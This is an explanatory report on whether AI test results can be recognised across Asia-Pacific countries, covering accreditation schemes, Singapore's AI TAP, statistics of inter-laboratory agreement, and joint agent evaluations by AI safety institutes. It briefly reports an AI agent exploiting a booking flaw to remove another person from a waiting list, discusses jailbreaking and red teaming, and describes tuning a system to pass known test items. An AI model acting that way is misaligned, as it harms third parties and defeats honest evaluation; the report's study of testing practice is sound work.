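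The applicant sends its documents three months before the visit, which normally lasts a full week. During the visit, the team reads files and checks, among other things, that the applicant sends assessors with the right expertise to each laboratory. Team members also go out to watch those assessors examine laboratories, which APAC calls witnessing. APAC requires at least one witnessed assessment for each main scope, such as testing or inspection.

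The team presents its findings at the closing meeting, including nonconformities (failures to meet a requirement) and comments (suggestions for improvement). The applicant normally has one month, and never more than three, to find the cause of each nonconformity and correct it. At least two reviewers from outside the team leader's organisation then check that the evidence supports the team's conclusions, and the signatories hold a 30-day ballot. Team members may not vote on their own evaluation, and the signatories can't approve an applicant with a nonconformity still open. APAC aims to finish the process within six months of starting the evaluation.

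Signatories are re-evaluated at least every four years, and earlier if something important changes. They must report changes in ownership, senior staff and the use of subcontractors. If a signatory leaves findings uncorrected, or if APAC upholds a serious complaint against it, APAC can suspend it, normally for up to six months. A suspended signatory must tell the laboratories it accredits and stop issuing certificates that mention the arrangement. A testing firm could therefore lose the international standing of its accreditation through no fault of its own. If APAC withdraws recognition, the signatory also loses its membership and normally has to wait two years before reapplying.

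APAC does not publish its evaluation reports, but an accreditation body may show its own report in confidence to an interested party. A Korean regulator with doubts about the Singapore Accreditation Council could ask the council for its latest report. A private hospital could ask too, though it would have less leverage.

In return, each signatory agrees to treat the others' accreditations as equivalent to its own and to encourage users to accept the results. These undertakings bind only the accreditation bodies. APAC says that Global ACI's worldwide arrangement also covers most of APAC's signatories. The Singapore Accreditation Council reports that it kept full recognition when Global ACI took over.

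### AI testing has no scope of its own

APAC divides some of its main scopes into named sub-scopes. It lists 20 for the certification of management systems, including food safety, aerospace and AI management systems. It lists none for testing, so a laboratory that tests chatbots falls under the same heading as one that tests concrete.

This has an advantage for AI testers because recognition is already in place, so nobody would need to negotiate a new agreement. If the Singapore Accreditation Council accredited the booking assistant's tester under ISO/IEC 17025, and the council's signatory status covers testing, KOLAS would have to treat that accreditation as equal to one of its own.

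The drawback is that the process doesn't require any foreign evaluator to look at AI testing in Singapore. The evaluation team must witness at least one assessment under the testing scope, but that could be of a laboratory that tests concrete. The team can choose to witness more, and it also reviews a sample of files, but it mainly learns whether the accreditation body runs its assessments well and picks suitable experts. It may not check whether the chosen expert can tell a good red-teaming exercise from a poor one.

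A named sub-scope gives limited protection because an existing signatory can add one under a main scope it already holds by declaring that it meets the requirements. APAC's management committee reviews the declaration, but evaluators don't examine the new sub-scope in full until the signatory's next regular evaluation. In principle, an accreditation body could hold recognition for AI management systems for almost four years before a foreign peer watched it assess a certifier.

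APAC would like to do more with AI, but AI testing is still missing from the list of sub-scopes. *Smart Assurance*, an APAC brochure from June 2026, lists validating AI decision systems among the uses of accredited assessment and cites a draft specification, ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3. It also credits accredited assessment with "50% faster clinical acceptance" of AI diagnostic platforms, without giving a source.

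### Laboratories with an accredited AI method

The clearest example of an accredited AI laboratory in the region is an institute at Dong-Eui University in Busan, in south-east Korea. It added ISO/IEC TS 4213 to its KOLAS accreditation in 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Dong-Eui University Busan IT Convergence Components Research Institute Expands AI Sector*. The newspaper calls the institute the first in the south-east to issue accredited reports under international AI standards, which suggests that laboratories elsewhere in Korea were already doing so.

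ISO/IEC TS 4213 is a specification for measuring how well a machine-learning system sorts things into classes. It applies to one of the booking assistant's tasks, separating urgent messages from routine ones. The assistant's score of 194 out of 200 is its recall, the share of truly urgent messages that it catches. An assistant that forwarded every message to staff would be useless but still score 200 out of 200, so a proper classification test would also include routine messages and count the false alarms. The Singapore firm's report doesn't give a false-alarm count. The specification is much less useful for the other two findings, because coaxing a chatbot into giving medical advice or leaking a booking isn't a sorting task.

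Asia Business Daily's *Dong-Eui University Busan IT Convergence Components Research Institute Designated* reports that in July 2025 the Industrial AI International Certification Forum also chose the same institute, along with six other organisations, as a testing agency. Korea's industry ministry and Korea Testing Laboratory set up the forum in 2022, and its foreign partners include the German body VDE and the Swiss firm CertX. The institute may now run the forum's tests of classification performance and AI system quality. The forum's designation is separate from KOLAS accreditation, and APAC's arrangement covers only the accreditation.

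Other AI laboratories are hard to find because public registers use broad headings. KOLAS's register lists 839 testing laboratories. One is AIWORKX, which was accredited in February 2026 for four years and, according to the World Economic Forum's *AIWORKX*, supplies AI training data and software testing. The register lists both AIWORKX and a battery factory in Changwon under "Electrical Testing". A buyer would have to open the detailed scope to learn whether KOLAS accredited AIWORKX for any AI method.

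Companies can also overstate the benefits of accreditation. In an undated interview on Linkonbiz, a Korean firm with KOLAS accreditation for software testing says that 104 countries accept its reports. That number presumably refers to countries whose accreditation bodies take part in the worldwide arrangement, but regulators in those countries have not promised to accept the reports.

Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center plans to help private companies set up AI testing laboratories, according to Lin. It is unclear whether any laboratory in Singapore, Australia, India, Japan or China holds an accreditation like the one in Busan.

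The shortage of settled methods probably explains part of this. A laboratory may seek accreditation for its own method, but it must then do all the validation itself, and the assessor has nothing to compare the method with. For generative AI, published methods are only beginning to appear. ETRI, a Korean research institute, led more than five years of work on ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, which gives an overview of AI system testing. Singapore put forward its standard for benchmarking and red teaming only in April 2026, as Enterprise Singapore announced.

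### Singapore's programme for AI testers

Singapore set up its own programme, AI TAP, before those standards were ready, to assess firms that test generative AI applications commercially. The AI Verify Foundation handles the technical part, checking the testing services a firm says it can provide against guidelines such as Singapore's Starter Kit for testing applications built on large language models. The firm must also have a relevant track record, sound finances, enough capacity and a commitment to business activity in Singapore, and its declared line of business must match what it can do.

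Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. To renew, a firm must show that it has kept up with the field and meets any new criteria. The first five firms are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Ng Cher Pong, who heads the regulator behind the Foundation, said at the launch on 14 October that the programme recognises firms for specific testing skills and not for every type of AI system.

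The Foundation says accreditation does not cover emergent risks, differences between the tested system and the one a customer deploys, risks from integration with third-party systems, or anything that changes after the test. The integration exclusion matters for the booking assistant if another company supplies a clinic's calendar software, because the booking may have leaked through that connection. The Seoul hospital group should ask the firm whether its accredited scope includes such connections.

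The Foundation does not mention the Singapore Accreditation Council or APAC in its description of AI TAP, and no link to either is known. The council's own AI programme accredits only bodies that certify management systems. Singapore therefore has two national schemes that accredit bodies working on AI, but only the council, which runs one of them, belongs to the international system.

| | Accreditation by an APAC signatory | AI TAP |
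|---|---|---|
| Who examines the tester | A body such as KOLAS | The AI Verify Foundation |
| Who examines the examiner | Foreign peers, at least every four years | Nobody outside Singapore, as far as is known |
| Yardstick | ISO/IEC 17025 and a named method | Guidelines such as the Starter Kit |
| Impartiality | A requirement of the standard | Not among the published criteria |
| Duration | Four years in Korea | 12 months |
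| Suited to | Established methods | Generative AI, whose methods are still changing |

The published criteria omit impartiality, which is a real weakness because the first premise requires a tester to be impartial as well as competent. The Foundation may consider impartiality in practice when it assesses a firm's good standing. Its own position is also delicate, because it offers accredited firms introductions to possible customers. An accreditation body under ISO/IEC 17011 would have to treat such introductions as a risk to its impartiality, since it would be promoting the firms it judges. The arrangement is understandable in a young market with few testers, and it may well help good firms survive. A foreign regulator could still want to know how the Foundation keeps its promotion of firms separate from its accreditation decisions.

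The requirement of business activity in Singapore would also exclude a tester in Busan or Melbourne that did not want to open a Singapore office, however skilled it was.

To join APAC's arrangement in its own right, the Foundation would have to meet ISO/IEC 17011 and operate under it for three years. Counting from the launch, it could not qualify before October 2029. Until then, KOLAS has no duty to treat an AI TAP accreditation as equal to one of its own.

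### Skill at finding new failures

Critics of accreditation object that it tests whether a laboratory follows its procedure, which is a poor guide to whether the laboratory will find a failure nobody expected. The objection has particular force for AI because imaginative testers are better at jailbreaking, which means talking a product out of its own safeguards. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes the customers of AI TAP as companies that want outsiders to jailbreak their products. Suppose two firms each make 200 attempts to get medical advice out of the booking assistant, keep perfect records and calculate their uncertainty correctly. If one succeeds 8 times and the other 30 times, an assessor who looked only at the paperwork would still pass both.

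Even a careful test procedure can miss harm to other people. AsiaOne reports that, at the launch of AI TAP, Ng described a recent incident in which an AI agent exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system to remove another person from a waiting list. The clinic assistant can move appointments, so it might do something similar to find a patient an earlier slot. The Singapore firm could run all 600 conversations without a mistake and never notice that another patient had lost an appointment, because nobody had asked it to check for that.

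On the same day, Singapore published a second Starter Kit, for testing agents. It recommends examining what an agent does throughout a task, not just its final answer. A firm that followed this advice and read the calendar logs would have a good chance of spotting the lost appointment. A procedure can help testers find a kind of failure that someone has already seen, but the first discovery still depends on somebody's skill or luck.

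Defenders of accreditation can reply that assessors examine technical competence as well as paperwork, and can watch a firm's staff carry out a test. They can also keep the scope narrow. An accreditation for "AI safety testing" would mean very little, but an assessor could observe "attempts to obtain medical advice from English-language chatbots" in an afternoon. For a scope this narrow, the assessor could also prepare a chatbot with ten hidden weaknesses and count how many the firm found. Giving the same chatbot to several firms would make this proficiency testing.

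The reply works well for known types of failure but less well for new ones, because the assessor can only hide weaknesses she has thought of. Accreditations with narrow scopes describe what a firm can do more precisely, but each one covers less, so a firm might need a dozen of them to test one product.

Skill in red teaming also belongs largely to individuals. If the firm's two best attackers left for a competitor, its results would get worse even though its procedures stayed the same. Under a four-year accreditation with a visit every two years, that decline could go unnoticed for a long time, so AI TAP's 12-month term suits red teaming better. Japan AISI makes the related criticism that conventional assessment is too much of a one-off exercise for systems that keep changing.

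For now, the Seoul hospital group would benefit from considering the testers as well as the accreditation. It could ask who attacked the assistant, how many hours they spent improvising after they had finished the agreed conversations, and what problems they have found in other products that no list included. A firm with no such findings may have tested only good products, but the hospital would still have some reason to pay another team for a week's work on the filter.

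## When two laboratories' results agree

If the hospital group in Seoul paid a second laboratory to repeat the Singapore firm's test, its numbers would almost certainly differ. The Singapore firm found that the assistant passed 194 of 200 urgent messages to staff. The other laboratory might find 191, or 186. The second premise says that another competent tester's result would agree with the first, so anyone who relies on that premise needs a rule for how far apart two results can be and still agree.

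### Why the numbers differ

Two careful laboratories can get different scores for the same assistant for at least six reasons.

| Source of difference | How it could arise with the booking assistant |
|---|---|
| Items | One laboratory writes "I have chest pain" and the other "my chest has felt funny since lunch" |
| Prompts | One sends the message alone, and the other sends it after a long exchange about parking |
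| Settings | One lets the assistant write as much as it likes, and the other cuts it off after 50 words |
| Effort | One asks for medical advice once, and the other rephrases the request twenty times |
| Grading | One accepts "please call the clinic" as a pass, and the other accepts only an alert to staff |
| Chance | The assistant answers the same message differently on Monday and Tuesday |

Chance variation is hard to remove from tests of language models. Most models have a setting called temperature, which controls how random their wording is. *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, warns that answers still vary at the least random setting, zero, for example because of the way a hosting company processes requests in batches. Hosting companies can also run the same model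 differently. One may compress it to save memory or limit how much text it can read, and the model then performs worse there than elsewhere.

The effort shown in the table is what evaluators call "elicitation", or drawing out what a model can do. A laboratory that spends a week rewording its instructions to the model comes closer to the model's best performance than one that spends an hour. In red teaming, where testers try to make a model misbehave, the more diligent laboratory therefore reports worse results for the same product.

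### How far apart is too far

Suppose laboratory A runs 100 test conversations and the assistant passes 83, while laboratory B runs 100 of its own and the assistant passes 74. Canada's AI safety institute uses the first result as an example in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* and gives its 95% confidence interval as 74% to 89%. The same method gives 65% to 82% for laboratory B.

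The intervals overlap, which suggests that chance could explain the gap, but overlap is only a rough guide. If B had found 71 passes, the intervals would still overlap, and yet the gap would be just too large to put down to chance by the usual standard. A better test divides the gap by its standard error, which is the typical size of the variation that chance produces:

z = (0.83 − 0.74) / √(0.83 × 0.17/100 + 0.74 × 0.26/100) ≈ 0.09 / 0.058 ≈ 1.6

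If the true pass rate were the same in both laboratories, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 12% of the time. Statisticians conventionally start to doubt that a gap is due to chance when *z* is above about 2, so these two results are compatible.

Laboratories in other industries make the same comparison in proficiency testing, often with a measure called the En score:

En = (xA − xB) / √(UA² + UB²)

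Here xA and xB are the two results, and UA and UB are their uncertainties, normally twice the standard error. An En score between −1 and 1 counts as agreement. In the example, UA is about 0.075 and UB about 0.088, so En is about 0.8 and the two results agree. When both uncertainties are twice the standard error, En is half of *z*.

Now suppose each laboratory runs 1,000 conversations and finds the same rates, 83% and 74%. The uncertainties shrink by a factor of about three, En rises to about 2.5, and their results clearly disagree. The laboratories are as competent as before, but their smaller tests had too few conversations to show that a nine-point gap was more than chance.

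A recognition scheme that required only an En score below 1 would therefore favour small tests, because almost any two results would count as agreeing if each laboratory tested only ten conversations. The scheme would also need to set a minimum number of items or a maximum uncertainty. For pass rates of around 80%, the smallest gap that counts as disagreement depends on the number of items as follows.

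| Items per laboratory | Smallest gap that counts as disagreement |
|---|---|
| 100 | 11 percentage points |
| 200 | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.6 points |
| 5,000 | 1.6 points |

These are gaps between measured results. Each laboratory would need about 1,000 items for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points.

The number of test messages needed depends on the decision. Suppose the Seoul laboratory tested the assistant with 200 urgent messages and found 188 passes, or 94%, against 97% in Singapore. En would be about 0.7, so the laboratories would agree by the statistical rule. But only the Singapore result would meet the invented Singaporean threshold of 95%, so the same product would pass on one laboratory's result and fail on the other's. For a four-in-five chance of telling a 95% assistant from a 98% one, each laboratory would need about 600 urgent messages,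 three times as many as the Singapore firm wrote.

The formula is unreliable for rare failures. The Singapore firm saw one leaked booking in 200 conversations. If the Seoul laboratory saw none, the formula would give its result an uncertainty of zero, even though the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. For counts this small, laboratories should use exact methods and, if leaks matter, run thousands of conversations.

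The formula also assumes that the laboratories used different items. If they used the same 100 messages, they can compare results message by message, which is a much more sensitive test. Suppose the assistant failed the same 17 messages in both laboratories and nine more in B. The totals are still 83 and 74, and En is still 0.8. But if the differences were due only to chance, all nine would go in the same direction only about once in 250 times, so there is probably another cause, which the totals alone would not reveal.

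Agreement doesn't show that a test is valid, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. If both laboratories wrote messages that name the symptom plainly, both might find 97% without discovering that the assistant ignores patients who are vague. Laboratories that use the same automated grader will also share its mistakes, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it appears.

### One model in three government laboratories

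In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested the same model to see whether their results would match. All three belong to the network that later published the July 2026 guidance (the Network). They chose Llama-3.1 405B, a large model that anyone can download, so no developer could change it partway through the tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results.

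One of the tests was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Each problem has a single correct number as its answer, so grading requires very little interpretation. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples, yet the model scored 96.4% in the American test and 89.9% in the Singaporean one.

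The institutes shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to the limit each had set on the length of the model's reasoning and to the code that extracted the final answer. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

A second test, SQuAD2.0, checks reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage doesn't answer. The institutes deliberately used different prompts. The British institute gave basic instructions and no examples, Singapore's gave basic instructions with four examples, and the American one had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the model scored 73.3 with the British prompt, 77.5 with Singapore's and 82.7 with the American one.

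The British and American institutes gave margins of error that match one standard error, and Singapore's can be estimated from the 1,319 questions in GSM8K. These margins are enough to calculate En scores.

| Test | Results compared | Gap in points | En |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, before correction | Singapore 89.9, US 96.4 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| GSM8K, after correction | Singapore 96.2, US 96.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
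| GSM8K | UK 94.8, US 96.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| SQuAD2.0 | UK 73.3, US 82.7 | 9.4 | 9.4 |

The institutes described their corrected GSM8K results as aligned, but the gap between the British and American scores is right at the limit of what counts as agreement. Since all three institutes used the same questions, comparing the results question by question might well have shown that the gap exceeded that limit.

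The two large gaps have different causes and need different remedies. The GSM8K gap came from technical choices that nobody had meant to affect the results, and the institutes could remove it. On SQuAD2.0, the American institute measured what the model can do when an expert tunes the instructions, and the British institute measured what it does with ordinary ones. Neither made a mistake, but the British figure is more useful to a buyer whose staff will write ordinary instructions. The remedy for this second gap is to agree on the purpose before testing, and the institutes did discuss registering their methods in advance.

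The GSM8K episode shows the risk of relying on a foreign report alone. Singapore's institute is plainly competent, yet its figure of 89.9% was more than six points too low, and a reader could not have known this from the figure itself. The institutes found the problem because they had three results to compare and were meeting every week. Under an agreement to exchange only final reports, countries would have accepted the 89.9% figure.

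### Agents

An AI agent uses tools and takes many steps, so laboratories can diverge at more points when they test one. The booking assistant, which reads and changes a calendar, is a simple agent. The Network's second exercise covered languages and cybersecurity, and its third, published in July 2025, tested agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the participants in the third as Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, Korea and the United Kingdom. The United States didn't take part, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of who does what in such exercises, found no later exercise.

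In the cybersecurity half, the British, Australian and EU teams ran two openly released models, E and F, on two sets of hacking puzzles, one of 40 tasks and one of 79, with ten attempts at each task. They first ran a common baseline to check that their set-ups were consistent, and then each team varied the settings one at a time.

Chance had a large effect on the results. On the set of 79 tasks, Model F solved 45 in some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39. A laboratory that ran the test with one attempt per task would have got a different list of passes each time. Uncertainty fell with extra attempts up to about the fifth, then levelled off.

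Some settings mattered less than the teams expected. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect, and raising the amount of text a model could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments) produced almost no extra successes. Temperature mattered for one model, which Seah and colleagues identify as Model E in their statistical analysis but as Model F in their closing recommendations.

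Faults in the test environment were a more serious problem. A keyword search found signs of them in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. One task told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", and that error alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required the agent to download a file that the test machine couldn't reach, and both models failed all ten times. If one laboratory had corrected the file name and another had not, they would have reported different abilities for the same model.

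The other half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore ran all the tests, 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and the other institutes marked the results in the languages they knew. Because only one institute ran the tests, they couldn't show whether two laboratories would get the same answers from an agent, but they did show how often automated and human graders disagree. Two language models marked the same records as the human graders. One model disagreed with the human marks on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%.

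Many of the disagreements came from unclear rules. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, people failed it because it had partly complied, while some of the automated judges passed it because it hadn't finished. People also disagreed with one another, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. The two agents passed on average 46% and 23% of the tasks, so changing the grader could change the results considerably.

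Singapore and Korea then ran the same agent tests in two laboratories, which the larger exercise had not done. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 office and customer-service scenarios, six from each institute. In one of Singapore's scenarios, an agent has to send outside partners a meeting summary without revealing that its own company is considering suing them. The institutes used the same three models, marking criteria and automated judge, but each built its own testing software. They ran every scenario ten times with each model. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent did everything correctly and safely, excluding 17 runs that hit a length limit in Singapore's software. The En scores are calculated from these counts.

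| Scenarios from | Model | Singapore's software | Korea's software | En |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 10 of 60 | 9 of 60 | 0.1 |
| Singapore | B | 35 of 60 | 21 of 60 | 1.3 |
| Singapore | C | 14 of 60 | 16 of 60 | 0.2 |
| Korea | A | 12 of 56 | 12 of 60 | 0.1 |
| Korea | B | 20 of 55 | 19 of 60 | 0.3 |
| Korea | C | 10 of 52 | 11 of 60 | 0.1 |

Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce with independently built software. On this measure, five of the six comparisons agree, so the results look more reproducible than that. But with about 60 runs and pass rates near 20%, the comparisons would not have detected a gap of less than about 15 percentage points.

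Similar totals can also hide different behaviour. On the Korean scenarios, Model C did everything right in 19% of runs in Singapore and 18% in Korea. In Korea's software, however, the judge couldn't apply 19% of the safety criteria because the agent had never reached the step where it might have leaked something. The figure for Singapore's software was 2.5%. An agent that fails early has no chance to do harm, so a reader could mistake its failure for safe behaviour.

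The two laboratories would also have given a buyer different advice. In Singapore's runs, Model B led overall on both correctness and safety. In Korea's runs, Model B was still the safest, but Model A met more of the correctness criteria. Baek and colleagues don't isolate the cause. The laboratories' software simulated the human user in different ways, connected the agent to different versions of some tools and stopped long runs at different points, and any of these differences could have contributed.

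The grading went much better than in the earlier exercise. When people checked a tenth of the records, they agreed with the automated judge on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. These figures count single criteria, whereas the earlier ones count whole tasks, so the comparison somewhat overstates the improvement. Much of the improvement probably comes from how the institutes wrote the criteria. They asked whether an email disclosed an API key, a kind of password that programs use, rather than whether it disclosed sensitive information. The Singapore testing firm could do the same for the booking assistant by asking whether a reply named a medicine or a dose. Graders will rarely disagree about that, though they may well disagree about whether a reply was medical advice.

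### What the Network has agreed

The Network's members soon turned some of these lessons into common guidance. They met in San Diego in December 2025, and in February 2026 a UK AISI post, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, listed the points they agreed on. The full guidance followed in July, when they met in Seoul.

Its clearest rule is that evaluators who compare models should always use the same scoring criteria and graders, because otherwise they may be measuring differences between graders. Prompts and settings may vary with the purpose. Evaluators should keep the prompt constant if they want to know which model performs best with it, but may tune it for each model if they want to know what each can do. They should record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. If the three institutes had done this in 2024, they would still have got different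 results on SQuAD2.0, but readers could have seen why.

The guidance also recommends that evaluators tune on one set of items and report results on another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. This is sensible because a prompt tuned on the test questions will do better on those questions than on new ones. But it leaves a small test with few items for the final score. If the Singapore firm tuned its method on 150 of its 200 urgent messages, it would have 50 left for the reported score, and each missed message would change that score by two percentage points.

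Automated graders need checking against human judgement on a representative sample. The guidance also calls for records much like those under ISO/IEC 17025, plus the model's host and the exact version of the test code. A laboratory in Seoul could use these records to look for the kind of fault the institutes found in 2024.

The guidance leaves out most of what the booking assistant needs. It covers automated tests of models, mainly of their capabilities, that evaluators take from existing collections. It excludes red teaming, tests of agents and the interpretation of results, although it notes that many of its practices also suit agents. The Singapore firm, however, wrote its own conversations, tried to provoke medical advice and tested a system that can change a calendar. If a Korean regulator asked whether 97% is good enough, that would be a question of interpretation. The guidance may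 later cover agents, since UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the members will turn to them next.

The Network built on NIST AI 800-2, a document from the US standards institute NIST, and refers readers to it for detail on choosing benchmarks, settings and code. NIST released it as a draft for public comment shortly before February 2026, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The Network added advice for third-party evaluators, especially on elicitation. The Australian government contributed through its own institute. Its Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* presents the resulting guidance as help for organisations that assess models for governments and businesses.

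Formal standards take much longer to produce than the Network's guidance. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, the Korean-led overview of AI system testing, took more than five years, while the Network went from its San Diego meeting to finished guidance in about seven months. But ISO documents have advantages for recognition, because national standards bodies vote on them and an accreditation body can name one in a laboratory's scope. The Network's guidance is advice, and two laboratories could follow all of it and still get different results, because it leaves the items, prompts and marking rules to them. For results to match closely, somebody has to specify those for a particular kind of product, as the OECD's guidelines do for each kind of chemical test.

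### What a report has to disclose

A foreign laboratory can check a result only if the report says how the first laboratory got it. In its post on the subject, Canada's institute makes transparency the default and lists what every report should contain at minimum:

- the purpose of the test and the uses to which the result applies
- the method, including the items, the scoring and the reasons for choosing them
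- the exact model or system, with its version, settings and instructions
- the uncertainty of the result and its other limits
- any conflict of interest

For the booking assistant, the third item would have to cover the filter, the service list and the calendar connection as well as the rented model. The fifth would include the fee the booking company pays the testing firm and any other work the firm does for that company.

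Published results fall far short of this standard. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the temperature or the prompt. Developers reporting on their own models left out these details most often. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so nobody could compare laboratories. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. That is weak support for the second premise, though many of these organisations weren't trying to match one another's methods. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for describing the circumstances of an evaluation, found that most existing reports omit the evaluators' backgrounds and conflicts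 of interest.

Evaluators are trying to agree on better practices. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes Evals-Consensus, a project that consulted people from policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice using the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing how the group replied. By June the project had published its first guidance, which recommends shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026).

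It is easier to agree that reports should be complete than to agree on a template. When the Network's members met AI companies in San Diego, they couldn't settle how flexible a template should be. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, and found that the importance of each piece of information varied with the reader's role. A rigid template would make the Singapore report easier to compare with a Korean one, but it might leave no place to record the calendar connection.

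Some information should stay out of public reports. Canada's institute gives three examples: data that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system, successful methods of getting round a model's safeguards, and test items that developers could train on. It suggests matching the level of detail to the audience. The public would get a general description, governments and other trusted bodies could see more under suitable controls, and the developer may need the full details of a weakness to fix it.

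Under that approach, the Singapore firm could publish a few sample messages and send the rest to a Korean authority in confidence. Deciding what to show the booking company is harder. The company needs to know which six urgent messages its assistant missed, but once it has seen all 200, it can adjust the assistant to pass them all without improving how it handles other patients. Canada's institute thinks that only withholding a large share of the items will reduce this risk substantially. The firm could withhold 100 messages from the company and give them to a laboratory in Seoul to run on the next version. If the assistant then passed 99% of the messages the company had seen and 90% of the others, the Korean authority would know to rely on the 90% figure.

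## Whether two countries are asking the same question

The third premise of the argument for recognition is that the test measures what the importing country needs to know. A Korean authority could check the Singapore firm's records, have the withheld messages rerun in Seoul and believe the score, but still find that the score is not relevant to its own rule. That rule might concern the staff who receive urgent messages, or patients who never use the assistant, and an accurate count of 194 out of 200 would not settle either point.

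### Words, maps, methods and pass marks

Governments call their AI rules "aligned" when they share anything from a glossary to a threshold. Which of these they share matters to a company that wants to use its test report in another country.

| What two countries share | In the booking example | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| A vocabulary | Both define "human oversight" in the same words | Whether either country requires it, and of whom |
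| A crosswalk (a table matching the items of two frameworks) | An item on oversight in one framework sits beside an item on oversight in the other | How an assessor checks the item |
| A test method | Both send the same 200 urgent messages and count the alerts to staff | The score the assistant needs |
| A pass mark | Both require 95% | The difficulty of the messages, unless the method is also the same |

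Singapore and Korea could copy their definition of human oversight from the same ISO/IEC standard without anyone working out which Korean requirement corresponds to which Singaporean one. If officials then drew up a crosswalk between the two sets of requirements, they might reasonably pair Singapore's "urgent requests reach a person" with Korea's "people supervise the system". But the Singapore firm would check its item by sending 200 messages, while a Korean assessor might read the clinic's staff rota and ask who can switch the assistant off.

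If both countries used the same method, that difference would disappear, but they could still set different pass marks, so the assistant's 97% could pass in Singapore and fail in Korea. Using the same pass mark would not help on its own either, because one country's messages may be much harder than the other's.

ETRI, the Korean institute that led the ISO/IEC overview of AI system testing, says that work provides test methods needed under both Korea's AI Basic Act and the European Union's AI Act. A common way to measure data quality, performance and bias would be useful under both laws, but it would not make their requirements the same. The Korean Act doesn't require anyone to pass an outside test.

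### Singapore's crosswalk with the American framework

The region's best-known crosswalk links Singapore's AI Verify with the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute. AI Verify is a voluntary framework that companies use to check an AI system against 11 principles, such as safety, fairness and human oversight. Companies answer some of its questions with documents and others with technical tests. The NIST framework, also voluntary, divides AI risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. NIST and Singapore's media and technology regulator published the crosswalk in October 2023.

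A company that has finished an AI Verify exercise can use the crosswalk to see which parts of the NIST framework it has probably dealt with and which it has missed. This saves reading time, and the crosswalk is more authoritative than a consultant's table because both agencies agreed on the matches.

The crosswalk between the NIST framework and AI Verify doesn't establish that evidence for an item in one is sufficient for the matching item in the other. It can't match pass marks, because the NIST framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate and AI Verify doesn't set ethical standards for companies. It also doesn't commit any American or Singaporean regulator to accept a report.

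Crosswalks also can't be combined reliably. Suppose Singapore matches "urgent requests reach a person" with an American item, "the organisation defines and assesses human oversight", and Korea matches the same item with its own requirement for a supervision plan. Both matches are fair, but anyone who combined them would wrongly conclude that the Singapore test covers the Korean requirement. A company could pass the test without having a plan, or write an excellent plan for an assistant that misses half the urgent messages. If a region mapped a dozen frameworks to NIST's, the mappings would be a useful index but wouldn't justify treating any two frameworks as interchangeable.

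### What seven countries require

Most of the region's general AI laws and policies don't require a third-party test, so a foreign test often has no official requirement to meet. The table covers only those general rules. Laws on medical devices, banking or privacy may add their own requirements.

| Country | Is a third-party test required? | Who may test | Does a foreign result count? |
|---|---|---|---|
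| Korea | No, but providers of "high-impact" AI must make an effort to get certified | Certifiers such as the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA) | No rule known |
| Singapore | No, AI Verify is voluntary | The company or a firm it hires | Buyers decide |
| Japan | No | Left open | No rule known |
| China | No, but many public generative AI services need a security assessment | The provider or a third party | No recognition known |
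| Vietnam | Yes, for listed high-risk systems | A recognised certifier for listed systems; for other high-risk systems, also the provider | No arrangement for AI known |
| Australia | No general requirement | Left open | Buyers and sector regulators decide |
| India | No general requirement | Left open | Buyers and sector regulators decide |

Singapore publishes guidance and encourages companies to use it. According to the law firm Rajah & Tann, the draft Starter Kit drew on lessons from a pilot that began in February 2025, and the regulator then asked industry to comment on the draft. It recommended tests for particular risks. A Korean company selling in Singapore would therefore face no general AI test at the border, though a Singaporean hospital could ask for one.

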